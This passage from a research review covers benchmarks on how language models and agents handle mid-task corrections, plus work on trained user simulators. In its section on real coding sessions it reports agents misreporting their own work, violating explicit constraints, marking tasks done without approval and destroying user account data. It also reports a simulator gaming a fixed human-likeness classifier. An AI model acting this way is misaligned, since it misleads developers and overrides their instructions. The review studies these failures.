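| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

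When half of the problems were incomplete, the model learned to abstain from almost every problem. Abstaining is also a crude response to a vague message, since the reward only requires the model to write "Abstain". A question about the missing detail would help the user more.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models to ask such questions. Their method starts from the observation that a model already knows how to solve the problem when it gets everything at once. In the first stage, supervised training teaches it to wait or to ask for a specific missing detail. In the second stage, the model acts as its own teacher. One copy sees all the pieces in one message, while the other goes through the split conversation and writes its own replies along the way. Training then pushes their predictions for the final answer together:

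$$L = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{t \in Y} D_{\text{JS}}\left(p_t^{\text{one message}} \,\|\, p_t^{\text{split}}\right)$$

Here $Y$ is the set of token positions in the answer, the $p$'s are the two copies' probabilities for the next token, and $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. Only the copy in the split conversation changes.

On maths problems split across messages, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 44.7% to 71.7%, matching the 71.5% it had scored when given the whole problem in one message. Phi-4, the largest of the five models at 14 billion parameters, improved from 61.2% to 82.4%, compared with 89.4% in one message. Overall, the models reached 92% to 100% of their one-message scores. For the smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, the improvement came with a drop from 60.2% to 52.6% on problems given in one message.

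The first stage alone, which mainly taught Llama-3.1-8B to wait before answering, raised its score to 55.6%, closing about 40% of the gap to its one-message score. Early answering therefore seems to cause some of the loss. There may be other causes too, although some of the remaining gap arose because the model now waited too long.

Telling a model to wait until the user had supplied every necessary value was much less effective than training it to do so. The instruction helped Phi-4 (67.9%) but made Llama-3.1-8B worse (31.3%).

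Chen and colleagues trained a model on piecemeal instructions written by GPT-4o, and it became better at handling incomplete requests. Synthetic user messages therefore don't have to teach a model bad habits. What a model learns from them depends partly on whether they leave anything out. However, the gains may be smaller with people, because GPT-4o-mini played the user in the main test, with pieces produced in the same way.

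### From missing details to corrections

The pieces of a split instruction are easier to understand than a correction because they don't refer to one another. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, the pieces had to make sense in any order after the opening message, so the researchers removed references such as "the other one". The simulated users also rarely objected to wrong answers, although some sent messages such as "No, I want to sort in XYZ way".

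One variant of the experiment is closer to a real correction. After the last piece, the user says the earlier answers were wrong, lists every detail again and asks for another attempt. The models did better than in the ordinary split conversations but worse than when they got the full instruction at the start. So wrong answers earlier in the conversation seem to do some harm even after a very explicit correction.

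Chen and colleagues ran a test with retracted details. The simulated user gave a false value, such as a price of $250 for a pair of shoes, and later wrote "I had the shoe price wrong, they're $320.00". Their trained Llama-3.1-8B solved 69.5% of these problems and 71.0% of the same problems without the false values. This is encouraging, but the test used only 20 problems and only the trained model, so it doesn't show whether training helped with retractions in particular. The correction also names both the item and the new value, whereas a person might just write "320 sorry".

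The most recent results, from July 2026, are in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* by Tack, Laban and Neville. They built conversations in which the user adds details, changes earlier ones and switches to related tasks, with two changes of each type per conversation. They worked backwards from a question with a known answer. If the question is about restaurants in Brooklyn, for example, the user might first ask about New York and change the location later. Every conversation ends with the original question, so that question's usual scoring still applies.

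| Task | GPT-5.5, one message | GPT-5.5, changing request | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one message | Gemini 3.1 Pro, changing request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 99.0% | 80.5% | 98.0% | 82.0% |
| Database queries | 80.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% | 72.0% |
| Web search | 65.0% | 57.0% | 51.0% | 40.0% |
| Software engineering | 86.0% | 80.0% | 86.0% | 84.0% |

The losses on software engineering, the task closest to what coding agents do, are small for these two models. GPT-5.5 solved three fewer of the 50 problems. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 fell to zero on the same task. GPT-5.1, at least, tended to use up its 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching through files, so its zero reflects how it used those calls more than whether it understood the user.

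The maths results are harder to explain. All nine models in the study, strong and weak, scored between 73.5% and 83.0%, and GPT-5.1 did slightly better than GPT-5.5. Perhaps the ability to track changes hardly improves from one model to the next. But the same pattern would appear if the conversion had made about a sixth of the problems ambiguous, since no model could then solve them reliably. Having people solve the problems from the same conversations would show which explanation is right.

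Tack and colleagues also varied the number of each of the three types of change separately on maths, and accuracy fell as each number increased. Revisions therefore cause some of the loss, along with added details and new tasks. However, the revisions are tidily worded. In the basic setup, each change opens with a stock phrase such as "Wait, I forgot to mention" and then gives the new detail in full. In all of these conversations, the user also waits for the assistant to finish before writing again.

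## How agents handle corrections to work in progress

An agent halfway through a task may already have changed files, filled in forms or sent messages. A correction at that point affects the work it has done as well as the work still to come.

### What the agent has to do

Take the invented sign-up page again. The user has asked for a page for the running club's race on Sunday 9 May, and for an email telling the members about it. So far the agent has read last year's page, built the form, put the date in the heading, set entries to close a week before the race and sent the email. It is adding a field for T-shirt sizes when the user writes "sorry its june not may". The agent now has to do five things:

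1. Notice the message before it does more work based on the wrong month.
2. Work out which earlier instruction the message replaces. The month has clearly changed, but 9 June would be a Wednesday, so the agent should ask about the day.
3. Keep the work that is still valid, such as the form and the half-finished T-shirt field.
4. Undo the rest. This includes the closing date for entries, which the user never mentioned but which the agent worked out from the May date. The agent can't unsend the email, so it has to send a correction.
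5. Go back to the T-shirt field.

Whether the agent notices a correction in time depends partly on the software around the model. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a message sent while Claude Code is working joins a queue, and the agent reads it once the running tool calls finish. An interruption discards the rest of the turn. Queuing is less disruptive, but it doesn't help if the user wants to stop the running command.

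A correction also affects what the servers running the model should keep. Zhang (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, gives the example of a user who tells a coding agent to keep the existing API (the interface that other programs rely on) and change only the code behind it. The server should block any remaining output from the old plan but keep the results of processing the repository, because the new plan needs the same context.

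Some developers train the model itself to work out what a message changes. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a research agent that learns to distinguish a new objective from a question about progress. The agent starts a new task when it receives a new objective, carrying over the work that is still valid, but answers a question briefly while the work continues.

### What the agent can undo

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes:

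| Class | Can the agent undo it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing to undo | Reading last year's page |
| Reversible | Yes, exactly | Putting the date in the heading |
| Compensable | No, but a further action can make up for it | Emailing the members |
| Irreversible | No | Paying a non-refundable deposit for 9 May |

Zhai and colleagues also propose a rule for how far back an agent should go. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, returns to the step just before it, undoes or compensates for everything after that point, and replans the rest. They prove that this minimises compensation and discarded work. The proof assumes that the earlier work fits the new request as long as its compensable and irreversible actions do.

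That assumption fails for the sign-up page. The first compensable action that conflicts with the new date is the email, so the agent returns to the step before it. At that step the heading already contains the wrong date, and the agent has to catch it when it makes its new plan. The rule also discards the T-shirt field, which was correct.

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on simulated tasks such as planning an event, with DeepSeek-V3 as the agent. Each revision contradicted something the agent had already done. A judge model scored the results from 1 to 5, and the token counts include the tokens it used.

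| Response to the revision | Quality | Completed steps discarded | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (agent had the revised request from the start) | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Start again | 3.17 | 11.4 | 116,600 |
| Return to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.8 | 136,800 |
| Add the message and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the message | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

Returning to the earliest conflict gave about the same quality as starting again and discarded far fewer steps. But it used more tokens, perhaps because an agent that starts again has a shorter history to process at each step.

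Whether undoing work helped depended on the kind of revision. When the revision added requirements, carrying on scored about the same as following the rule (3.63 and 3.60). When it narrowed the request, carrying on scored 1.92 and following the rule scored 2.72.

Agents can also repeat work they could have kept. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana and Man, 2025) tested customer-service agents on conversations in which the user's goal changes. In the shop tasks, the rate of redundant tool calls was above 80%.

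### InterruptBench

Zou and colleagues built InterruptBench from 165 tasks on realistic websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a flawed version of the request and a message that fixes it. The message supplies a missing detail (an addition), corrects a wrong one (a revision) or withdraws a condition (a retraction). The flawed request and the message together mean the same as the original task, so its automatic check still works. The researchers reviewed all the messages by hand.

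The agent first carries out the flawed request to the end. The researchers then replay that run up to 60% of its actions, insert the message and let the agent continue. In a run of 15 actions, for example, the message arrives after the ninth. They measure the share of tasks that the agent completes within $k$ further actions:

$$\text{success within } k \text{ actions} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } n_i \le k}{N}$$

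Here $N$ is the number of tasks, and $n_i$ is the number of actions the agent needs to complete task $i$ after the message. A task the agent never completes counts as a failure for every $k$.

On additions, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of the tasks within ten actions and 55% within thirty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from about 40% to 44%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33% to 38%. The three open models, from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, completed between 23% and 30% within thirty. Most successes came within the first ten actions, so allowing more actions would probably add little.

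Some agents might succeed without using the message at all. To measure this, Zou and colleagues also scored runs in which the agent never received it, using the same check for the corrected request. Their counts give these final success rates for Opus:

| Kind of message | With the message | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 55% | 13% |
| Revision | 54% | 2% |
| Retraction | 52% | 30% |

(The appendix captions for revisions and retractions swap two labels. These percentages follow the main text's definitions, which match its success curves.)

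The 30% success rate for retractions is surprisingly high. Each message was supposed to be necessary, so an agent that kept obeying the withdrawn condition should have failed. Many of those conditions apparently made no difference to the answer, so the gain of about 21 percentage points is a better measure of how well Opus handled retractions than its 52% success rate.

Zou and colleagues don't report how well the same agents do when they get the corrected request at the start, so it is unclear how many of Opus's failures came from the interruption and how many from the difficulty of the websites. Opus's success rate rose from 21% with one interrupting message to 42% with three, but this doesn't show that agents cope well with repeated interruptions, because each message supplied information that the agent needed.

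At least some of the failures come from mishandling the message. In one task, the agent had to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University and had begun with a route from downtown Pittsburgh. The user then wrote that the trip should start at Randyland, a local landmark. In the failed run, the agent didn't properly update the starting point on the map and reported times for the old route. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and had the website recalculate the route.

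The paper also concludes that weaker models do worse when the interruption comes later. This finding isn't reliable, because the results table has identical figures for Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.1 at three of the four interruption points, including the figures for each website. At least one model's figures were probably copied by mistake.

### The cost in tokens

On additions, the message changed the average number of actions by less than one for every model, but it increased output tokens by 8% for Opus, 22% for Sonnet and 44% for Haiku. Nearly all of the increase came from tasks that the agent failed both with and without the message, which means that much of the extra deliberation did not improve the outcome. Haiku wrote an extra 2,624 tokens on average in those tasks.

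Opus wrote 28% fewer tokens on revisions and retractions with the message than without it. Without the message, the agent was still working on a request that was wrong or too narrow, which probably took longer. These differences therefore combine the extra tokens used to handle an interruption with the tokens saved by having a better request.

### What the test leaves out

InterruptBench is also limited by synthetic data, because a model wrote its user messages. The prompt asked Claude Opus 4.5 for concise updates in a "realistic user/customer tone", but simulators in earlier studies often didn't sound like people despite similar instructions. Opus also scored highest of the six models, which may be because its own phrasing is easier for it to process or because it is the strongest model. Rerunning the test with messages rewritten by people would help show whether the synthetic messages are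 a good substitute for human ones and whether Opus benefited from its own phrasing.

The tasks also omit whole kinds of correction. In every task, the agent has followed its instructions and the user has made a mistake or left something out, so no message resembles "stop, wrong folder". Each message also has to change what the right answer is, so no user repeats a request word for word, as one did in the README session that Baumann and colleagues reproduce.

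### Old instructions that keep their influence

The IntentFlux benchmark compares changing a request during a conversation with giving the corrected request from the start. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned 125 tasks, including code, maths and database queries, into conversations in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. The changes come before the agent gives its final answer, so the benchmark tests keeping track of a request more than stopping work in progress.

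Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59.2% of the tasks when it got the final request directly. It solved 34.4% with a few changes along the way and 18.4% in the hardest version. GPT-5.4 fell from 60.8% to 37.6% and 22.4%. The other six models had similar drops.

Conversation length alone doesn't explain the lower scores. In a control test, the user gave the final request at the start and then sent messages confirming that nothing had changed. The average score was 0.734, close to the 0.778 when the whole request came in a single message. In conversations of the same length where the user did change the request, the average was 0.469.

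The researchers also tried giving the agent an exact list of the final requirements just before it answered, while leaving the old conversation in place. This raised the score of one model, Qwen3.5-122B, from 0.367 to 0.549, still well below the 0.778 it reached with a single message. So working out which instructions still apply is only part of the problem. The old conversation also contains plans and conclusions based on outdated instructions, which may still affect the answer, as the closing date for entries would in the running-club example.

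In tasks that required function calls, agents often put a replacement value in the wrong place, so an agent can notice a correction but apply it to the wrong part of the request.

Keeping an updated list of active requirements raised the score from 0.367 to 0.467. But ordinary recaps of the conversation with the same token budget did about as well, so the list format may not matter much.

### Evidence from real coding sessions

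Recorded sessions also include corrections of the agent's own mistakes. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* analyses 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Of these, 5,785 come from SWE-chat, and the rest are chat histories that developers exported with a tool called SpecStory and put on GitHub.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 look for episodes of misalignment, meaning breakdowns that become visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back. A second pass removed episodes that the quoted messages didn't support, which cut the number from 29,896 to 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. An episode can have more than one label:

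| What the agent did | All episodes | In a code editor | In a terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
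| Got a command or tool call wrong | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

In 44.10% of the episodes where the agent misread the developer, the developer's request had been underspecified. These cases make up about 12% of all episodes. In one, a developer asked "could we paginate?" and the agent built a page that loads more items as the reader scrolls. The developer then wrote, "how do i navigate to the next page!?" The agent took this complaint as a literal question and replied that there was no need to, because the page already had infinite scrolling.

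Agents also make the opposite mistake. When another developer asked "why is slide 2 showing landscape", the agent assumed this was a complaint and changed the format of the slides. The developer had wanted the whole presentation in landscape. Training an agent to treat more messages as corrections could make such errors more common.

Constraint violations are harder to attribute to unclear wording. In 73.68% of them, GPT-5.4 judged that the agent had failed to follow a clear instruction and found no more specific cause. Some agents kept asking for confirmation when the developer had told them not to, or marked tasks as done without the developer's approval, even after repeated pushback.

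In one of the most serious cases, a developer wanted users to be able to log in without a password. The agent's changes replaced the store of user accounts and destroyed existing data. The developer's objection was furious and profane, but it stated the problem explicitly. The agent's next changes would still have deleted the accounts again, and the developer had to object a second time. The first objection was explicit, so better reading of terse messages might not have prevented the second attempt.

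*TellOnce* (2026) addresses repeated violations without retraining the model. A separate program turns a correction into a rule, determines when the rule applies, and checks the agent's later actions against it where possible. The program still has to interpret the correction properly, and it uses the recent conversation to work out what the user means.

The causes assigned to the errors are less certain than the errors themselves, so the figures of 44.10% and 73.68% are approximate. GPT-5.4's cause labels matched the experts' agreed labels 72% of the time, and the two experts had initially agreed with each other only 65% of the time.

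Most episodes wasted the developer's time and reduced their trust but did no other damage. Only 11 caused hard-to-reverse damage to a system. Episodes became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, while constraint violations and misreported work made up a growing share of them. A category's share can rise because other errors fall faster, so this doesn't necessarily mean agents got worse at following constraints.

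### Why the study gives no misreading rate

A resolution is recorded in the log for only 9.33% of the episodes. The outcome of the others is unknown, but some may have been resolved too, since a developer who gets a working fix often moves on to the next request.

In 91.49% of resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after explicit correction. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. These figures probably understate how often agents correct themselves, because the researchers found episodes by looking for pushback and so usually missed mistakes that the agent fixed before the developer objected.

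For the same reason, the study can't show how often agents misread corrections. That would require a sample of all corrections, including those the agent handled well, and a check of what the agent did after each one. The study uses corrections mainly as evidence of earlier mistakes, so an agent that understood every correction immediately would still produce an episode each time the developer pointed out a mistake. If an agent misreads a correction and the developer then edits the code by hand without saying so, the log may contain no sign of the second failure.

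Episodes were also much less common than pushback in SWE-chat. Terminal sessions had about five episodes per 100 user messages, whereas Baumann and colleagues labelled nearly half of prompts as pushback. One episode can cover several messages, and the stricter filter removes doubtful cases. The SWE-chat labels also include changes of mind.

Researchers could better estimate how often agents misread corrections by sampling some from these logs and checking whether the next reply did what the developer asked. Benchmarks that replay recorded sessions take a similar approach.

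### Resuming after an interruption

Voice assistants have to resume their work whenever a caller interrupts. In *IHBench*, Tang, Salimi and colleagues (2026) tested 27 configurations of voice models on 428 interruptions in simulated calls about matters such as insurance claims and medical appointments. A judge model checked each reply against criteria for that interruption, such as accepting the new information and continuing from the right place.

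Only 25 of the interruptions were corrections, and in each one the caller changed something they had said earlier. The best models passed 76% of the time and the worst 28%, with a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points for most models. In one example, the assistant is reading back an email address when the caller says it has no hyphen. A good reply confirms the new address and then sends the summary that the assistant had been about to send, while a poor one only confirms the address.

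Many models did worse when the caller only said something like "mm-hm". The assistant should then finish its sentence. OpenAI's models did so 7% to 31% of the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 models 62% to 68%, and the newer Gemini 3 and 3.1 models only 13% to 32%. When models didn't finish the sentence, they often started again or responded to the "mm-hm" as if it needed an answer. Trouble processing the audio doesn't seem to be the cause for Gemini, since its overall results were almost the same when the models read transcripts. As in InterruptBench, a model wrote the conversations, so interruptions from real callers might give different results.

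*Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a navigation benchmark called PIFR. An agent moving through a simulated building finishes its current step, carries out an inserted task, and then returns to its original list of instructions from wherever it has ended up. The inserted task adds to the original list but doesn't correct it. When the agent resumes, it gets its next instruction again, so it doesn't have to remember where it left off.

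PIFR's main lesson for tests of corrections is that they should score how well agents resume interrupted work separately, because overall success can rank systems in the wrong order on that ability. In one setting, the paper's own method completed 51.7% of all steps, slightly more than the 49.6% of an existing system called MTU3D. But on the first step after returning to the original list, it succeeded only 49.0% of the time, compared with 56.1% for MTU3D.

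## User simulators trained on human messages

Models prompted to act as users are polite and wordy. The alternative is to train a model on the user's side of real conversations, as Kong and colleagues did with Socratic. Naous and colleagues used far more data to train UserLM, which also follows a goal and can end the conversation.

### How UserLM learns to write as a user

Naous and colleagues began with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat. Many were near-duplicates, and 81,196 of them came from a single prompt template. They removed the near-duplicates, which left 384,336 conversations, and split these by user so that no user's messages appear in both the training and test data. This gave 343,951 for training, 22,442 for validation and 17,943 for testing.

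GPT-4o then summarised what each user wanted. If a user asked for five beautiful sights in Algeria, it would write only that they wanted recommendations of places to see there. Developers need to give the simulator a goal to steer it towards a task, but the summaries are deliberately vague because the simulator tends to repeat a complete description back.

During training, the model learns to predict the user's next message from the goal and the conversation so far. In the notation used earlier, it learns $p(m \mid z, h)$ directly. A conversation with $K$ user messages gives $K+1$ training examples, one for each message and one that trains the model to produce a special token that ends the conversation. Naous and colleagues trained two Llama base models on 1,047,930 of these examples, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 8 billion (UserLM-8b).

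They first measured how well the models predict what people write, using perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{p_\theta(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tokens of the human messages. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. The second test set, PRISM, contains 8,011 conversations from a different source.

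| Model, given the user's goal | WildChat | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | 48.13 | 40.86 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 21.40 | 36.29 |
| UserLM-1b | 7.78 | 10.33 |
| UserLM-8b | 4.33 | 7.42 |

### Why a base model is a better start

Naous and colleagues also trained UserLM from instruction-tuned models. On PRISM, the 8-billion-parameter version had a perplexity of 27.25, while the version trained from a base model had 7.42 with the goal in its input and 14.92 without it. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, had an average confidence of 57% that a person had written the messages when UserLM was trained from an instruction-tuned model, compared with 80% when it was trained from a base model.

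The researchers suggest that base models start out closer to real users because they are trained mostly on human text, whereas developers tune assistants on synthetic data. The table doesn't support that starting advantage. Before any user training, the base model predicted people's messages worse than the instruction-tuned one did, perhaps because it hadn't learned the chat format. But the instruction-tuned model was harder to train to imitate users, so instruction tuning has a lasting effect on how a model writes users' messages, although it may not affect how well the model understands them.

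Starting from an instruction-tuned model doesn't always produce a worse simulator, either. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) repeated the training with an instruction-tuned Llama model and a newer, larger release of WildChat, keeping only conversations with several user messages. Even before further training, the resulting simulator beat UserLM-8b on every measure of realism and accuracy they used. Better data may have made up for the worse starting model.

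### Staying in the user's role

Six further tests compared UserLM-8b with GPT-4o prompted to type lazily, make occasional typos and spread information over several messages.

| Test | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 94.6% | 74.4% | 94.0% |
| Overlap with the wording of the goal (lower is better) | 2.7% | 7.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending the conversation when the person did (F1) | 63.5 | 1.4 | – |
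| Pangram's confidence that a person wrote it | 80.2% | 3.3% | 90.2% |
| Staying in the user's role | 94.0% | 38.9% | – |
| Sticking to the original request | 94.7% | 71.0% | – |

In the role test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, usually answered its own question. In the last test, the user asks who sang a certain song, and the assistant suggests exploring unusual musical instruments instead. GPT-4o accepted such suggestions more often than UserLM-8b did. This test is the closest to a correction, since a real user would probably repeat the question. However, neither test has human figures, and some people would accept the change of subject.

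The overlap score mostly measures copying, though it is meant to measure gradual disclosure. A user could reveal everything at once in new words and still score well. Gul and colleagues measured the pace of disclosure directly. In conversations of up to six turns, people conveyed 56% of their requirements in the first message, while two prompted simulators conveyed 70% to 77%.

### What lies behind the 17-point fall

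Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o solve 65 of the split maths and coding problems from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, ten times per problem with each simulated user. This is the experiment in which GPT-4o's score fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM-8b replaced a second GPT-4o as the user. The paper attributes the fall to more realistic users. Its appendix gives the results by task and suggests a less interesting explanation for much of it:

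| | Maths, GPT-4o as user | Maths, UserLM-8b | Code, GPT-4o as user | Code, UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's score | 85% | 46% | 70% | 63% |
| Pieces of information revealed | 97.1% | 76.5% | 79.1% | 76.6% |
| Conversations with added demands | 0.5% | 40.2% | 1.1% | 45.5% |

Every piece of a maths problem was necessary, and UserLM-8b left out almost a quarter of the pieces, which is more than one on average in a problem with five. If the user in the snowball problem never mentions melting, the assistant will answer three hours and be marked wrong, even if it understood everything the user said. Missing information could therefore explain the whole fall in maths. The averages imply that about 20 of the 65 problems were maths, so maths contributed roughly 12 of the 17 points.

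On code, both simulators revealed about the same amount of information, and the score fell by only seven points. Wording alone doesn't explain even this difference, because UserLM-8b often made up extra requirements. About a third of these were example test cases, which could help the assistant if they were correct. Other requirements could lower the score. For example, one simulated user asked for the function to be called "rabbit", and an assistant that complied would fail any test that called the function by its original name.

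The researchers also restricted UserLM-8b in this experiment because its unfiltered output wasn't good enough. They prevented it from ending the conversation, repeating itself verbatim or starting a message with "I", "You" or "Here". They also discarded messages of more than 25 words, since these tended to give away the whole problem. Some of the gradual disclosure therefore came from these restrictions rather than from training on human messages.

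Seven points is a better estimate than 17 of how much realistic phrasing lowers GPT-4o's performance, but it is still rough. Naous and colleagues could get a cleaner estimate from their existing conversations by scoring only those in which the simulator revealed every required piece of information and added nothing.

### Why UserLM does worse on customer service

On τ-bench's customer-service tasks, UserLM-8b scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index of Zhou and colleagues, while prompted GPT-4o scored 71.2.

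Most of the 9.2-point gap between UserLM-8b and GPT-4o comes from how they handle information. UserLM-8b scored 50.8 on the index's information component and GPT-4o scored 84.4, which accounts for 5.6 points of the gap. UserLM-8b averaged 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, per message, compared with 2.6 for people. It also sounded certain too often and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. It scored higher than GPT-4o on error reaction (80.0 compared with 72.4), although that component is only a rough measure.

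UserLM-8b is probably much smaller than GPT-4o, but size can't be the main reason for its low score. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model of similar size, scored 69.5 with only a prompt.

The unfamiliar domain may matter more, since UserLM learned from people chatting with ChatGPT. But it doesn't always outperform other simulators in a familiar domain. In the WildChat comparison by Mehri and colleagues, UserLM-8b ranked first on writing but seventh on coding, with a divergence of 0.349 compared with 0.246 for the best simulator, even though it had trained on some of the test conversations.

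Long instructions are the most convincing explanation. UserLM learned from one-sentence goals and had to supply the details itself. A τ-bench customer has a fixed name, a fixed order and a list of conditions, and a simulator that makes up its own details will ruin the task. Gul and colleagues tested longer goals while keeping the domain the same, using WildChat conversations. UserLM-8b conveyed 88% of a one-part goal but only 47% of a seven-part goal. GPT-5.6-Sol, a much newer OpenAI model given only a prompt, went from 96% to 68%.

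Zhou and colleagues' agent succeeded less often with the four simulators fine-tuned to act like people than with actual people, which they also blame on poor instruction-following. As in the maths experiment, a lower success rate may mean that the simulated user failed at its task.

For now, a fine-tuned simulator is better for realistic phrasing in open-ended chats, and a prompted one is safer when the simulated user has to convey exact facts. Training an assistant to handle corrections requires both realistic phrasing and accurate facts, because a correction such as "sorry its june not may" is useful only if June is the correct month.

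### Repetition and other human failings

Fine-tuning on human conversations can also exaggerate some human habits. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, gave models the start of a real meeting or debate and had them write the next 30 turns for all the participants. They did this with GPT-4.1 as it comes and with a version fine-tuned on 1,450 human examples. A second model, o4-mini, counted ten kinds of awkward behaviour. The table gives the average number of turns with six of them when the models wrote one turn at a time:

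| Behaviour | People | GPT-4.1, prompted | GPT-4.1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 |
| Redundant information | 0.38 | 1.46 | 2.44 |
| Misunderstanding | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Interruption | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Evasive answer | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Unclear intent | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

Fine-tuning brought back some misunderstandings, interruptions and unclear remarks, but still fewer than people produce. It also made the model repeat itself about five times as often as people do. In one meeting, the simulated participants kept agreeing with each other ("Exactly", "That's right", "Alright"). When o4-mini rated whole conversations for consistency and collaboration, the fine-tuned model and the humans scored almost the same, so overall ratings alone would not have revealed these differences.

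Prompting was no easier to control. Kamoi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the list of behaviours and asked it to match their frequency in the conversation so far. When it wrote one turn at a time, it produced nearly all of the behaviours far too often.

The counts are approximate. o4-mini counted 42 turns with unclear intent and 12 interruptions, while five human annotators counted about 10 and about 33 on average. The larger limitation is that meetings differ from chats with an assistant. The researchers also ran a test on 25 chatbot conversations, but only with the prompted model.

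People often complain about a reply by repeating their request. If a simulator repeats requests for no reason, an assistant trained with it might learn to ignore repetition, which is a useful sign that its last answer was wrong.

The problem doesn't seem inevitable in chats. Gul and colleagues found that 33% of people's messages only repeated information they had already given, compared with 24% for UserLM-8b and 45% for GPT-5.6-Sol. However, these figures cover only task requirements, so they wouldn't include a string of empty agreements. UserLM-8b also needed a filter against verbatim repetition in the problem-solving experiment, so it does still repeat itself.

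### Rewarding accuracy and realism together

Gul and colleagues tried to fix UserLM's loose hold on its goal with reinforcement learning. Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, first learns from WildChat messages and then practises whole conversations with an assistant. The reward for each conversation is

$$r = r_{\text{quality}} \times (r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}})$$

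Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its goal, repeats an earlier message verbatim or slips into the assistant's role, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the goal's parts that the simulator conveys. Naturalness is 1 if a small classifier classifies the messages as human. The last term adds 0.2 for ending the conversation once every part of the goal has been mentioned and subtracts 0.2 for ending it too soon. A simulator that conveys four of five parts, has its messages classified as human and ends the conversation too soon scores 0.8 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.6. It would score 0 if it had copied its goal word for word.

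The researchers retrain the classifier every 25 steps. When they left it unchanged, the simulator settled into a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that fooled the classifier but that other detectors caught easily. Only 11% of those conversations passed as human, compared with 42% when there was no reward for naturalness. Using a language model as the judge was also worse than using no naturalness reward.

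Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had more success with a language model as judge in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*. Their judge scores how hard it is to tell a simulated message from the real user's, given that user's history. Simulators trained on these scores beat the alternatives on chats and Reddit discussions, including in human evaluations. Access to the user's earlier messages may make judging easier, but this is a guess, since the two projects used different tests.

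For their main result, Gul and colleagues count a conversation as valid if it passes the quality check, conveys at least 80% of the goal, ends properly and gets past at least one of three detectors. The last column shows the average score, out of 100, from the strictest detector, which they trained separately for each simulator.

| Source of the user's messages | Goal conveyed | Passes as human | Valid | Strictest detector |
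|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% | 0.3 |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% | 12.7 |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% | 25.3 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% | 9.4 |
| People | 96.0% | 100.0% | 80.2% | 96.4 |

The gain in accuracy is large and matters most for complicated goals. When a goal had seven parts, 13% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with almost none of the earlier simulators'. UserLM-2.0 had an advantage because it was trained on measures similar to those in the test.

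The gain in realism from reinforcement learning is doubtful. The share of UserLM-2.0's conversations that passed as human rose slightly, but only because more of them fooled the detector Pangram. The other two detectors, including the strictest, flagged more of them than before. UserLM-2.0 also used 59 words for each part of the goal it conveyed, while people used 34.

A more basic limitation for corrections is that the detectors can't check whether a complaint fits the reply it follows. They read only the user's messages, because the assistant's replies would have revealed which conversations were simulated. A simulated user who writes "no, the other one" after a good answer could therefore still pass as human.

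### Objecting at the right moment

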